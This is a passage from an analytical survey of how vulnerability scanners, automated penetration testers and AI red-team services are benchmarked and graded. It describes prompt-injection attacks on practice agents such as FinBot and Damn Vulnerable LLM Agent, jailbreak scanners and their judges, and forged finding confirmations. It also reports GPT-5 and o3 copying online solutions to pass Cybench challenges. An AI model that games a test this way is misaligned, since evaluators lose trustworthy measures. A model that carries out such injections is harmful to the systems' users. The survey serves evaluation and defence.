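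Examiners usually go further and keep the target private. Candidates for the OSCP, a widely held certificate for penetration testers, attack unfamiliar machines on a private network under supervision and then write a report. Hack The Box, a training site, has long asked users not to publish solutions to a machine until the site retires it. Chen used a similar safeguard for scanners in the 2014 WAVSEP comparison, which also used "various undisclosed verification platforms", according to Packet Storm's *The Web Application Vulnerability Scanners Benchmark* (2014).

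Mistakes in a private examination are harder to find because outsiders can't inspect its answer key. Outsiders found many of the mistakes in Juliet's key because it was open to anyone. If candidates get different sets of machines, the examiner also has to make sure that the sets are equally hard. The examiner has only a few trial runs to judge the difficulty of a new private target, whereas Juice Shop's developers could adjust their star ratings using years of feedback from users.

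None of the studies above tested whether people who do well on a practice application also do well on client work. The correlation may be weak for two reasons. Juice Shop announces each solved challenge and lists those that remain, while a client's application does neither, so the tester has to decide when to stop looking. Clients also need a report their developers can act on, which the score board doesn't assess.

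A firm that employs many testers could check whether their scores on a test application predict how well they test client systems. It could give them all the same private application and a fixed amount of time, mark their reports, and record which flaws later came to light in the client systems each had tested. Some clients' systems have more flaws than others and get more scrutiny afterwards, so the firm would need many engagements for each tester, or several testers on the same system, to make a meaningful comparison.

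## Scanners and testers built on language models

A job applicant who has read the Juice Shop walkthroughs can complete its score board without much skill. Those walkthroughs may also be in a language model's training data, which includes vast amounts of text and code from the internet. The same data may include Juliet's source code, the OWASP Benchmark's answer key and public accounts of thousands of real flaws. A test is contaminated when it or its answers are in a model's training data.

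Conventional vendors tune their scanners on purpose, but contamination can happen without anyone intending it. A vendor that builds its scanner on another company's model may not know what the training data contained, so it cannot promise that memorized answers didn't raise its score. A buyer can sometimes find the rules or settings that a conventional vendor changed, but whatever a model has memorized is spread across billions of numbers, with no rule to inspect.

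A language model also reads the names and comments that an ordinary analyzer ignores. In *OpenAnt*, Korda and Evron (2026) describe a vulnerability finder built on Anthropic's Claude models and explain why they did not grade it on the usual suites. They argue that Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark are probably in the training data, that Juliet's file names state the type of flaw, and that the Benchmark has similar patterns. Knowing the type would not be enough for a good score on the Benchmark, because every category has about as many decoys as flaws. In Juliet, the function names also show whether the code is flawed.

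Korda and Evron's evidence that memory raises scores is indirect. They cite a finding from *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), a study of 83 software engineering benchmarks, that models passed up to 4.9 times as many leaked test items as unleaked ones. The study also found that few items had leaked, with averages of 2.8% in Java benchmarks and 0.7% in C and C++ ones. One Java benchmark reached 55.7%, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular suite. Korda and Evron also cite research in which models were 10.5% more accurate on synthetic code such as Juliet than on real code, but Juliet's cases are so much simpler that this could happen without contamination.

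### What happens when the names change

Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, ran the renaming test on the OWASP Benchmark itself. They asked 22 models to find the flaws, then renamed the variables, methods and classes and asked again. They published precision, recall and F1, the equally weighted F-score, for the best ten. The Benchmark scores below are estimates from those figures, assuming that the researchers used all 2,740 cases:

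| Model | F1, original | F1, renamed | Benchmark score, original | Benchmark score, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.86 | 0.86 | 69 | 70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 68 | 62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.84 | 56 | 61 |
| Deepcoder (14B) | 0.72 | 0.66 | 41 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.69 | 26 | 5 |
| CodeLlama (70B) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 5 | 1 |

F1 greatly overstates how well the weaker models distinguish flaws from decoys. A tool that flagged every case would have an F1 of 0.68 on this suite, so CodeLlama could barely tell the two apart even before the renaming. GPT-4o lost nearly all of its ability to do so after the renaming, although its F1 fell by only 0.05. The renaming had little or no effect on the stronger models.

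Renaming shows how far a model depends on labels, but it is a weak test for contamination. GPT-4o's score may have fallen simply because code is harder to understand without meaningful names, even if the model had never memorized the suite. A steady score like o3-mini's does not rule out memorization either. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026), a study of how well models restore meaningful names to disguised code, warns that a model may recognize public code from its context and recall the original names.

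A better test for memorized answers would change the code so that the correct answer changes too. In the Benchmark's list decoy, for example, changing one number makes the safe case vulnerable. A model relying on the memorized answer would still label it safe. Johnson and colleagues changed only names, so we cannot tell from their results whether any model would make this mistake.

Heavier rewriting can reduce detectors' performance further. *AttackonCTF* (2026) tested detectors on code from hardware security competitions that had been rewritten to look different but behave the same. One detector's detection rate fell from 83.3% to 54.3%, and its accuracy fell from 67.2% to 15.5% because it raised many more false alarms. The paper attributes this to the models mistaking textual differences from a reference version for flaws. If so, they were relying on a shortcut, but not on remembered answers.

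*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) also found that five models fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities were fragile when the code changed but its meaning did not. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that disguising code often makes models worse at analyzing it but occasionally makes them better at finding flaws.

### Three comparisons with static analyzers

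Three recent studies that compare language models with conventional static analyzers seem to contradict one another. The most favourable to the models is *RealVuln*, by Pellew and Raza of Kolega.Dev, a company that sells a scanner. Its answer key has 796 entries, 676 flaws and 120 decoys, from 26 Python projects. Pellew and Raza tested three conventional analyzers, ten general-purpose models and two specialized security scanners. The general-purpose models all received the same instructions and worked as agents that could search the code, read files and run commands over many steps.

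Pellew and Raza rank the scanners by F3, a version of the F-score that gives recall nine times the weight of precision:

F3 = (10 × precision × recall) / (9 × precision + recall)

The table shows seven of the 15, with F1 and F3 on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Scanner | Type | Precision | Recall | F1 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | specialized | 39% | 81% | 52.4 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general model | 79% | 50% | 60.9 | 51.7 |
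| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | general model | 93% | 26% | 41.0 | 28.4 |
| Semgrep | conventional | 21% | 18% | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Snyk | conventional | 28% | 17% | 21.0 | 17.4 |
| SecLab Taskflow Agent | specialized | 61% | 8% | 13.7 | 8.4 |
| SonarQube | conventional | 61% | 7% | 11.8 | 7.1 |

Kolega.Dev's scanner, the authors' own product, comes first under F3 but sixth under F1, where Sonnet comes first. Judging by the recall and precision figures, it found about 210 more flaws than Sonnet and raised about 770 more false alarms, or nearly four for each extra flaw. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the buyer. Pellew and Raza disclose their interest and have published the answer key, the scanners' output and the scoring program, so anyone can rank the products differently. But they decided what counted as a flaw, and readers can't check whether familiarity with their own scanner influenced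 those decisions.

GitHub Security Lab made the other specialized scanner, which ran on GPT-5.4. It missed 92% of the flaws because it examines only three to five kinds of threat in each project. One specialized scanner ranked first in the F3 table and the other near the bottom, so the paper's distinction between specialized scanners and general-purpose models doesn't predict how well a scanner will score.

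If a scanner failed to finish a project, the scoring counted every flaw in that project as missed. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 19 of the 26 projects, so its F3 score of 47.7 partly reflects how reliably it finishes scans. The scoring also treated any report that matched nothing in the answer key as a false alarm, although whole applications usually contain flaws that nobody has listed. This probably understates the precision of scanners that report a lot, including Kolega.Dev's.

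"Real-world code", the phrase in the paper's title, is a generous description of its 26 projects, which are all deliberately vulnerable applications for teaching or hacking contests. Like WebGoat and Juice Shop, they are real programs in the sense that they have several files and use common web frameworks. But the 26 projects total only about 20,000 lines, with one listed flaw for every 30 lines. Production code has far fewer flaws per line, and they are not put there deliberately.

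Contamination is likely too, as Pellew and Raza acknowledge. They reply that memorizing that a file has flaws does not show a model which suspicious lines in it are safe. That is true if the model has memorized little more than that, but one that had memorized a walkthrough in detail would report all the listed flaws and none of the decoys, and so earn an excellent score. They also note that people wrote all the projects before language models became common. This rules out testing a model on its own code, but old public code is more likely to be in the training data.

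Contamination could also inflate the gap between models and conventional analyzers, the result the paper emphasizes most. The general-purpose models found 95% of the SQL injections, compared with 32% for the conventional tools, but walkthroughs cover SQL injection more than almost any other flaw. The models may well be better at finding it even without contamination, and RealVuln cannot separate the two explanations. The planned second version would be a better test because it would use projects published after the models' training.

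Konstantinov and Iarlykanova wrote 33 examples of flaws that are even harder for conventional analyzers to detect, and presented them in *Unsafe Code Detection Benchmark*, a talk at Black Hat Europe 2025. The examples are in Python with the Flask web framework, and the static tools found none of the flaws. In one example, a restaurant's website checks that a customer's tip is not negative. The check looks for the tip in the web address first, but the code that charges the customer reads it from the request body. A customer who sends a tip of 20 in the address and −50 in the body passes the check and receives 50.

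An analyzer that follows untrusted data finds an input, a check and a use of the input, and reports no flaw even though the program checked one value and used another. The other examples involve similar confusions, such as removing duplicate discount codes from one list and then applying the codes from the original. Konstantinov and Iarlykanova say that language models can often reason about such flaws, but warn that their results vary from run to run and that scanning large programs is expensive. The 0% is a fair measure of how the analyzers handle these kinds of flaw, but not of how many flaws they would miss in an ordinary application, because all 33 examples are of kinds that their methods handle badly.

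In the third study, *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?*, Yohn, Flancher and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that such models are not suitable for the job. They compared three open models with Bandit, a free static analyzer for Python. No model's recall exceeded 25% on any of three open-source projects, and scans that took Bandit less than a minute took the models one to four hours.

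But the researchers used Bandit's own output as the answer key, counting its 41 warnings of medium or high severity as the flaws to find, so no model could outscore Bandit. A model got no credit for finding a real flaw that Bandit had missed, and lost marks for failing to repeat any mistakes Bandit had made. The best recall, 25%, came from a project with four medium- or high-severity warnings, of which a model matched one. The study lists the models' recall as zero for another project, the package manager Yum, but Bandit gave no such warnings there, so recall is undefined.

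The models had serious faults of their own. They often named files or lines that did not exist, and they reported passwords written into the code where the program was loading them from outside in a standard way. However, they were small enough to run on a gaming laptop and were given one file at a time, while RealVuln's agents could look up whatever they needed in the rest of the project.

| Study | Code | Answer key | Models | Result |
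|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealVuln | public teaching applications | flaws marked by hand | large models working as agents | most models far ahead of static tools |
| Unsafe Code Detection Benchmark | 33 purpose-written logic flaws | the flaws the authors planted | AI tools, discussed alongside static ones | static tools found none |
| Yohn and colleagues | three ordinary open-source projects | Bandit's own warnings | small models, one file at a time | Bandit far ahead |

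These differences are enough to explain the conflicting results. The Bandit study is evidence against a simple way of using small models, but its results don't apply to the products in RealVuln. For a buyer, the most useful shared finding is that results depend heavily on the answer key, since whoever writes it can decide the winner before any scanner runs.

### Real flaws with their patches

The Open Source Security Foundation launched its CVE Benchmark in 2020 to try to avoid both invented flaws and disputed answer keys. It uses 218 publicly reported vulnerabilities in JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Van Schaik explains in the launch announcement that each scanner runs on the project before and after the repair. The two runs give the scanner's discrimination rate.

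A collection of past flaws from real applications avoids Juliet's main weakness, its unrealistic code. It automatically includes the frameworks those applications use, which volunteers could hardly keep up with in an artificial suite. The repaired version of the code is also a more natural decoy than most, since a programmer wrote it to fix a real problem.

Juliet pairs its flawed functions with safe ones, so Van Schaik goes too far in saying that synthetic suites make it impossible to see whether a tool recognizes a repair. The CVE Benchmark checks for false alarms only where the repair was made, so a scanner could raise thousands elsewhere in the project without affecting its result.

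Public CVEs are also open to contamination, because the vulnerable code, the repair and a description of the flaw are all online, often with links between them. A model trained after the repair may have been trained on all three. It may even recognize the repaired function because that version is in every later copy of the program.

In *TOSSS*, Damie, Makhanu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the vulnerable and repaired versions of 500 C and C++ functions and asked which version of each they preferred. On average, the models picked the repaired version 76% of the time when the prompt didn't mention security, and 78% when it asked for the more secure version. They may have preferred the repaired versions because they were safer, or because they were more familiar or had an extra check, which is often all that a repair adds.

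The obvious remedy is to test models on flaws that became public after their training ended. TOSSS makes this practical because it can add new CVEs automatically, but its published results come from an existing dataset. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) collected 417 Linux kernel CVEs, split them into those from before 2025 and those from 2025, and tested models on both the flawed and the repaired code.

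Contamination gave the models no measurable advantage. In 84% of the supposedly contaminated cases, the models' extra training data contained nothing useful to remember, for instance because it listed the CVE but not the vulnerable function. A model has therefore not necessarily memorized a flaw just because the flaw is public. However, the best model was right only 52.1% of the time, about two points better than a coin flip. Models that perform so poorly on everything can't show much of an advantage from memory, but stronger ones might.

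The finding also applies less well to Juliet or a Juice Shop walkthrough, where the answer appears next to the code or the attack. For a CVE, a model has to connect a short description to a change in one function among thousands.

### XBOW's 104 challenges

The same concern led XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, to commission its own test. The company had begun with public exercises, and in July 2024 its founder, Oege de Moor, reported in *Introducing XBOW* that the system had solved 75% of 543 exercises from training providers such as PortSwigger and PentesterLab. In an interview, Sequoia Capital's *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, he raised the objection that the model was probably repeating answers from its training data because the exercises were so well known.

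XBOW paid penetration testing firms to write new challenges. XBOW (2024) says it gave the firms a list of vulnerability types and let them design the challenges. They produced 104 small web applications, each with a hidden piece of text, called a flag, that a tester can obtain only by exploiting the application's vulnerability. In *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*, De Moor (2024) describes a contest on this set between XBOW's system and five professionals.

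XBOW reports that the most experienced of the five professionals solved 85% of the challenges within the 40-hour limit, the next best solved 59%, and all five together solved 87.5%. XBOW's system also solved 85%, in 28 minutes. The company ran the contest and commissioned the challenges, but this was still a much better test than the 543 exercises because no model could have had access to the answers. The comparison of speed is less informative because the 40-hour limit does not show how long the best professional needed for the challenges he solved.

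The set lost that protection when XBOW published it in September 2024. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) notes that XBOW has released no official solutions, to reduce leakage into newer models. But other people can write solutions, and the documentation for Shannon, a rival system, links to logs of Shannon's attempts. According to *Mako* (2026), a paper on another automated tester, each published folder contains the application's source code and a file with its difficulty and types of vulnerability. A tester with access to the folder would start with a strong hint.

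Later scores on the 104 challenges therefore depend on what the system could see:

| System | Solved | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| XBOW (2024) | 85% | before the challenges were public |
| MAPTA with GPT-5 | 76.9% | several cooperating agents |
| PentestGPT V2 with GPT-5.2 | 85% | specialized tools and memory |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | web address only; new random flags; average of two runs |
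| Shannon Lite | 96.2% | source code supplied; hints removed |

Keygraph's *Achieving 96.15% Success on a Hint-Free, Source-Aware XBOW Benchmark* says that the result for Keygraph's tester, Shannon, is not directly comparable with the earlier 85%, because Shannon had the source code and the earlier testers did not. Removing hints made the test harder and supplying the code made it easier, and the score doesn't show the net effect. An advertisement that gave only the two scores would therefore mislead buyers.

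Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) report the Codex result in *Baselines Before Architecture*, a study of how much of a high score comes from a vendor's own software. Codex is OpenAI's general coding agent, with no special security tools. They gave it the application's web address, hid the challenge files and planted a new random flag each time. Codex averaged 67.3% with GPT-5, 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. Adding detailed security instructions made the GPT-5 results worse.

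MAPTA scored 9.6 points higher than plain Codex with the same models, and PentestGPT V2 scored 5.2 points higher. The 5.2-point gap could easily be due to chance. With GPT-5.2, Codex solved 84 challenges in one run and 82 in the next, but 18 challenges were solved in only one of the two runs. This variation implies a standard error of about three points for a single run, and about 3.5 points for the difference between one published run and the average of two. A vendor that published the best of several runs could also gain five points without improving its tool.

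Random flags stop a model from repeating a flag it has seen, but it could still reproduce a memorized solution. Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using hidden challenges or altered versions of the public ones. They didn't alter any themselves, except to repair about 40 that no longer installed or ran properly. Mako's results hint at the problem, since its median number of steps was 7.5 for the easy challenges but only 2 for the eight hard ones. The difficulty labels may be poor, or the system, which the paper calls self-evolving, may have retained information from earlier attempts.

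The set no longer distinguishes good products from each other. Penetrify, a vendor that also advertises results on it, says that a score alone now means little and that XBOW itself considers the challenges largely solved across the industry.

### How an automated tester confirms a finding

A flag makes marking simple. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025), the paper that introduced MAPTA, praises XBOW's set because a challenge counts only if the attack works, so plausible but false reports get no credit. It considers applications such as Juice Shop and WebGoat unsuitable for testing advanced systems. A flag also shows that the tester exploited the intended vulnerability, if the challenge has no easier way to reach the flag. Juice Shop's score board leaves this unclear when somebody guesses the administrator's password.

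Flags measure only recall. All 104 applications are vulnerable, so a system never has to decide that one is safe, and false reports don't lower its score. Two products with the same score could raise very different numbers of false alarms for a customer.

A customer's application has no flag either, so the product must decide whether an attack succeeded. Korda and Evron had a model write an exploit, and an isolated environment to run it in, for each of the 190 findings that OpenAnt had kept in eight open-source projects. The exploits worked for 144 findings (76%). This is better evidence than a model's opinion, but the model wrote both the attack and the test of whether it succeeded. The result also doesn't show how many flaws OpenAnt missed, because nobody has a full list of the flaws in those projects.

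Many products confirm findings with fixed rules, such as looking for a database error in the response. In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) examined 15 such checks in one automated testing system and found that an attacker who controlled the response could fake a confirmation for nine of them. For example, one check looks for signs that a page reveals sensitive data without a login. In 88% of the cases tried, adding the sentence "no password is returned to the client" triggered versions of this check that searched for suspicious words.

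Whether a check resisted attack depended on where its evidence came from. The nine that failed all relied on text, status codes or timing that the attacker could control. The six that resisted used something the attacker could not control, such as a secret the tester had just generated or a separate request to see whether the server had really stored a change. Fujiyama and Shamim used this distinction to predict the outcome for 16 other checks before attacking them, and got all 16 right. Under the narrower kind of attack they had originally planned, they would have got 13 right.

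AI judges, which read the response and give an opinion, were harder to fool than the rules. An attacker had to control about 2% of the response (typically six characters) to fool the rule, but a median of 50% to fool the eight judges. However, the judges made more mistakes when nobody was attacking, and a panel of six confirmed only 55% of the findings that the rules had confirmed. Accepting a finding if either the rule or the panel confirmed it was worse still, because an attacker needed to fool only one of them and succeeded 99% of the time.

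Requiring evidence from outside the attacker's control, or agreement between separate checks, cut successful forgeries from 97% to zero, but it also cut the share of observed findings that the system confirmed from 100% to 18%. Fujiyama and Shamim recover the rest by sending doubtful cases to a person, so a customer would have to review about four in five of those findings by hand. The protection fails if the scanned server is hostile, because the server sees the tester's secrets. The study used only small open models as judges, and most of its evidence comes from one application.

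Fujiyama and Shamim extend the criticism to benchmarks that decide success by matching text, because the system being graded might produce the text without doing the task. A fixed flag in a public repository has this weakness, but a new random flag that the agent can't see in advance avoids it because the agent has to get the flag from the application. A buyer can test a product's own confirmation more directly by adding a few harmless pages that contain database error messages or the word "password". If the product reports these pages as confirmed vulnerabilities, it is matching words, even if it scores well on XBOW's challenges.

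## What this record implies for grading AI red-team services

A company that hires an AI red team pays people, software or both to attack its AI system, so that it can fix harmful or insecure behaviour before others exploit it. If the red team reports few weaknesses in a customer-service chatbot, the company cannot tell whether the chatbot is robust or the red team is poor. Buyers of security scanners faced the same problem earlier. In *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Spring and Bawa argue that AI red-teaming has to fit into ordinary software testing. If so, what buyers learned from grading scanners should also help in grading red teams, although AI systems fail in ways that make some of the old methods unreliable.

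### What a buyer receives

AI red-team services range from consulting to automated platforms. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) reports that many buyers cannot tell whether a vendor can test a real AI system or only run a packaged set of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). CrowdStrike's *AI Red Team Services*, for example, offers to find weaknesses that could allow unauthorized access and to assess how the customer has connected a language model to its other systems.

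The automated tools share a design, which Brokman, Hofman and colleagues describe in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) after testing four free ones. One component sends hostile prompts to the model, and another, the judge, decides whether each response counts as a failure. Garak, a scanner associated with Nvidia, reports every prompt, response and verdict. Giskard sorts the failures by type of attack and explains its verdicts.

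Vendors and researchers often summarize such results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks the judge counts as successful. A high rate can mean the system is weak, the attacks are good or the judge is lenient. A buyer who wants to grade the attackers therefore has to test them all against the same system and with the same judge, as a known-answer suite does.

The judges made many mistakes. Brokman and colleagues had no answer key, so they labelled over a thousand responses by hand, and found that a scanner could misjudge as many as 37% of attacks. The judges built on language models, in Giskard and Microsoft's PyRIT, were more reliable than those that searched for particular words. The tools have changed since 2024, but a buyer can still check a vendor's judge by labelling a sample of the responses it graded.

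In February 2026, OWASP published a guide to choosing among these vendors, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*. According to Help Net Security, the guide's good signs include reproducible attacks that unfold over several turns, tests written for the customer that lead to new findings, and human checks of serious findings. The bad signs include stock jailbreaks passed off as original work, promises of complete coverage, and tests that check only a model's text when the model can also act through tools. OWASP also warns against scores that a vendor cannot explain or reproduce.

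These criteria should help a buyer reject a careless vendor. But they mostly concern how a vendor works and what it discloses, so two vendors could meet them equally well and still find very different shares of a system's weaknesses. Vendors can also use the guide in their marketing. The security-testing firm usd (2026) presented it to companies within days of its release, in a post on how to choose the right partner.

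### Practice targets

The best-known public target is Gandalf, a game in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. ITWeb Brainstorm's *Duelling with Gandalf the gatekeeper* (2026) reports one million players. Simply asking for the password works on the first level, and each later level adds defences. Marking is easy because a player either extracts the password or does not. In *Gandalf the Red* (2025), Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues at Lakera, the security company that runs the game, released 279,000 attacks collected from players. Lakera has since added ten targets that more closely resemble real applications, according to GamesBeat's *Lakera launches hacking sim Gandalf*.

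Lakera advertises "the world's largest AI red team", with more than 35 million attack data points, presumably mostly from its players. That figure measures how much people have attacked Lakera's targets, not what share of attacks Lakera's products would stop or what share of weaknesses a Lakera tester would find.

WithSecure Labs' *Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent* (2023) is a chatbot that looks up a user's transactions, adapted from a hacking contest. It has two flags. An attacker gets the first by telling the chatbot that the current user's account number has changed, so that it fetches someone else's transactions. To get the second, the attacker has the chatbot pass a SQL injection to its database, which returns a user's password. The project's instructions include working attacks for both.

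OWASP calls its own target, FinBot, the "Juice Shop for Agentic AI". OWASP's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026) describes a simulated company whose AI agents sign up suppliers, look for fraud and process invoices. A malicious supplier can put instructions in its own data that later reach an agent working for an administrator or another customer. Participants can also tamper with the descriptions of the agents' tools. OWASP presents FinBot as a way to learn, not for grading anyone. Its *Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF)* walks through a challenge from the demonstration version.

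None of these targets would work well for grading a professional red team without changes. Gandalf tests one goal, the chatbot has two flags with published solutions, and FinBot shares Juice Shop's main drawback, which is that a tester can solve a challenge without finding the weakness behind it.

### Challenge sets

*AIRTBench* comes closer to a graded exam. Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) took its 70 challenges from a training platform run by their employer, Dreadnode. Twenty involve prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions, and others involve fooling image classifiers or reconstructing a model's training data. The attacker sees no source code and proves success by submitting a flag.

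The researchers gave most of the models ten attempts at each challenge. These were the results for four of the 12:

| Model | Challenges solved at least once | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 of 70 (61%) | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 of 70 (56%) | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o | 24 of 70 (34%) | 20.3% |
| Llama 4 | 7 of 70 (10%) | 1.0% |

Both columns are correct, but a vendor would naturally advertise the larger numbers. Llama 4's 10% comes from seven successes in 700 attempts, one for each challenge it solved. The right-hand column is more relevant to a customer who pays for a single attempt. The models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current products perform.

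Dawson and colleagues also report that models were more than 5,000 times faster than people on hard challenges. The human averages go up to 2,440 hours, or over 100 days, so they almost certainly measure the time from opening a challenge to solving it rather than the time spent working. Dreadnode's *Do LLM Agents Have AI Red Team Capabilities?* (2025) introduces the benchmark alongside the company's own platform and evaluation tools. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), which presents an automated red-teaming agent, repeats both the 61% figure and the 5,000-fold speed advantage.

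A newer set, from *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), contains 72 real, publicly reported vulnerabilities from 12 open-source AI agent projects. The system under test gets the project's source code and a running copy, but no description of the flaw. It has to attack through the interface an outsider would use, and a separate program checks whether the attack worked.

The researchers' own system succeeded 59.3% of the time, compared with 38.4% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex using the same model. Part of that lead came from using more tokens (the units of text a model processes), since Codex reached 46.3% when it could use as many. One project, GPT_Academic, supplied 22 of the 72 flaws. Without it, the researchers' system found and exploited 24 of 50 in one run and Codex 14. Withholding the descriptions doesn't remove the risk of contamination, since the flaws became public between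 2023 and 2025.

### What carries over from software testing

Four lessons from testing scanners probably apply to AI red-teaming. They are inferences from the cases below, because nobody appears to have published a blind comparison of commercial AI red-team services.

Public answers encourage vendors to tune their products to a test. ShiftLeft found that handling three snippets would have given it a perfect score on the OWASP Benchmark, and Suto reported that vendors had programmed their scanners with WebGoat's known flaws. Language models can also find the answers themselves during a test. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined models' attempts at Cybench, a public set of 40 security challenges, and found that GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet in three cases and o3 in one. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up and submitted the flag printed in it. AIRTBench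 also gave its models internet access, and nearly all its challenges are public.

Tuning to a test doesn't require dishonesty. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) compares public AI benchmarks to IQ tests, where coaching raises people's scores but makes those scores worse predictors of performance on other tasks. An AI red team that trains its staff on Gandalf will get better at extracting passwords, and perhaps at other attacks, but its Gandalf score will make the improvement look larger than it is.

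A test set needs decoys, or safe cases, to count false alarms. This inference rests on NSA's text-search example. AIRTBench and XBOW's 104 challenges have no safe cases. A vendor that sent its customer 500 supposed jailbreaks, 400 of them harmless, could still score very well on such a set.

Makers of AI targets have begun to include safe cases. Socket's *Damn Vulnerable AI Agent* describes a collection of practice agents, one of which, SecureBot, is hardened. In their study of Gandalf, Pfister and colleagues counted how often a defence blocked ordinary users, since a defence that blocks everyone is secure but useless. That measure grades defences rather than red teams, but the same reasoning applies to both.

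Even a hardened agent is a doubtful decoy if its safety depends on the model, because nobody can be sure the agent never fails. A buyer can avoid this problem by enforcing the safety rule in ordinary code. Suppose a shop's chatbot can issue refunds. The flawed version's refund tool pays whatever amount the model requests, while the safe version's tool looks up the order and refuses to pay more than the customer spent. An attacker may persuade either chatbot to promise a $5,000 refund on a $20 order, but only the flawed one will pay it. A red team that reports an unauthorized payment from both has not checked whether any money moved.

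The owner of a test should not sell a product that the test grades. The OWASP board set a precedent when it demoted the Benchmark over its use in Contrast's marketing. Ownership is just as mixed in AI red-teaming, where Lakera runs Gandalf and Dreadnode runs AIRTBench. FinBot belongs to OWASP, but vendors' staff are involved in it too. *OWASP FinBot CTF*, a description of a hands-on session about the target, lists Modalavalasa as both an OWASP contributor and chief architect at Straiker, a security vendor. Staff from the vendors SplxAI and Pensar were at an OWASP hackathon that featured FinBot to help participants scan their code.

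There is no evidence that any of these companies designed a target to favour its product. The people who know how to build a good test often work for companies that sell testing, so a strict ban on vendor contributions might leave few tests worth using. A more practical rule would let vendors contribute challenges but give somebody else the final say over the answer key and the published results.

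Results on planted flaws need checking against results on real ones. The main precedent is the Java tool in NIST's fifth exposition that did well on Juliet but found no real flaws. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, found a similar gap in an AI task. They asked agents to break defences meant to stop slightly altered images from fooling a classifier. The set has 51 defences in researchers' original code and 24 rewritten as simple exercises for a course.

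| Agent | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the exercises | 75% | 13% |
| Best on real defences | 54% | 21% |

The agent that did better on the exercises did worse on real code. The defences in both sets came from published research, so the difference probably lies largely in how hard the code is to work with, as it did for the scanners on Wireshark. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. The result also concerns image classifiers, and nobody appears to have made the same comparison for attacks on chatbots.

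### Failures without a line number

Juliet's answer key can give the file and line of a flaw, but when a chatbot reveals a customer's address, there may be no faulty line to list. The cause is a combination of the model's training, its instructions and the attacker's input, and the developers might be able to fix it in several ways. An answer key for such a system has to list outcomes, such as "the chatbot reveals another customer's address", instead of code locations.

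This makes findings hard to count. If a red team gets the address by asking in French, again by asking in verse, and again by posing as a police officer, it may have found one weakness or three. The flaw in WackoPicko's search box could also be counted once or many times, because the box appeared on every page, but one repair fixed them all. With a chatbot, the developers may not know whether the attacks share a cause until they have blocked one and tried the others again. A buyer should decide before the test that each outcome counts once, however many prompts produce it.

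The difference is smaller for agents, because much of an agent is ordinary software. Many of the flaws in Liang and colleagues' set are familiar, such as path traversal and SQL injection, and the set's answer key lists the entry point and the dangerous operation for each flaw. Buyers can grade a red team's search for such flaws much as they would a penetration test.

Whether an outcome is harmful depends on the customer's policy. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test whether models broke OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering one prompt would clearly break the rules, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be allowed. The earlier study had reported success rates of over 80% on these prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That study's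 adult content category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

Software suites have such disputes too, like the one over cookies in the OWASP Benchmark, but they usually affect a small part of the answer key. In a test of harmful speech they can affect most of it. A bank may want its chatbot to refuse medical questions that a clinic's chatbot should answer, so the same response could be wrong for the bank and right for the clinic. The buyer has to write down its own policy before the test, with examples of borderline cases, or the vendor will in effect set the policy through its judge.

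The judge can also distort comparisons between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relationship, which in words is:

reported success rate = (judge's true positive rate × real success rate) + (judge's false positive rate × (1 − real success rate))

In their example, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's responses. But it reports an average attack success rate of 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because it raises more false alarms on the first and misses more successful attacks on the second. This can happen in practice. They cite a study in which judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

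### Failures that appear only sometimes

A static analyzer that reads the same Juliet case twice normally gives the same answer twice. A language model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. If an attack works with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then:

probability of missing it in K tries = (1 − p)^K

If an attack works 5% of the time, a tester who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of never seeing it succeed. Sixty tries reduce that chance to about 5% (0.95^60). If the attack works only 1% of the time, the same reduction takes about 300 tries.

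A known-answer test can therefore measure how many tries a red team makes rather than how skilled it is. Suppose a buyer plants 20 weaknesses, and a suitable attack triggers each one 5% of the time. A red team that knows the right attack for every weakness will find about eight on average with ten tries at each, and about 19 with sixty, even though its skill hasn't changed. Buyers comparing vendors should give them equal numbers of tries, or at least record how many each one used.

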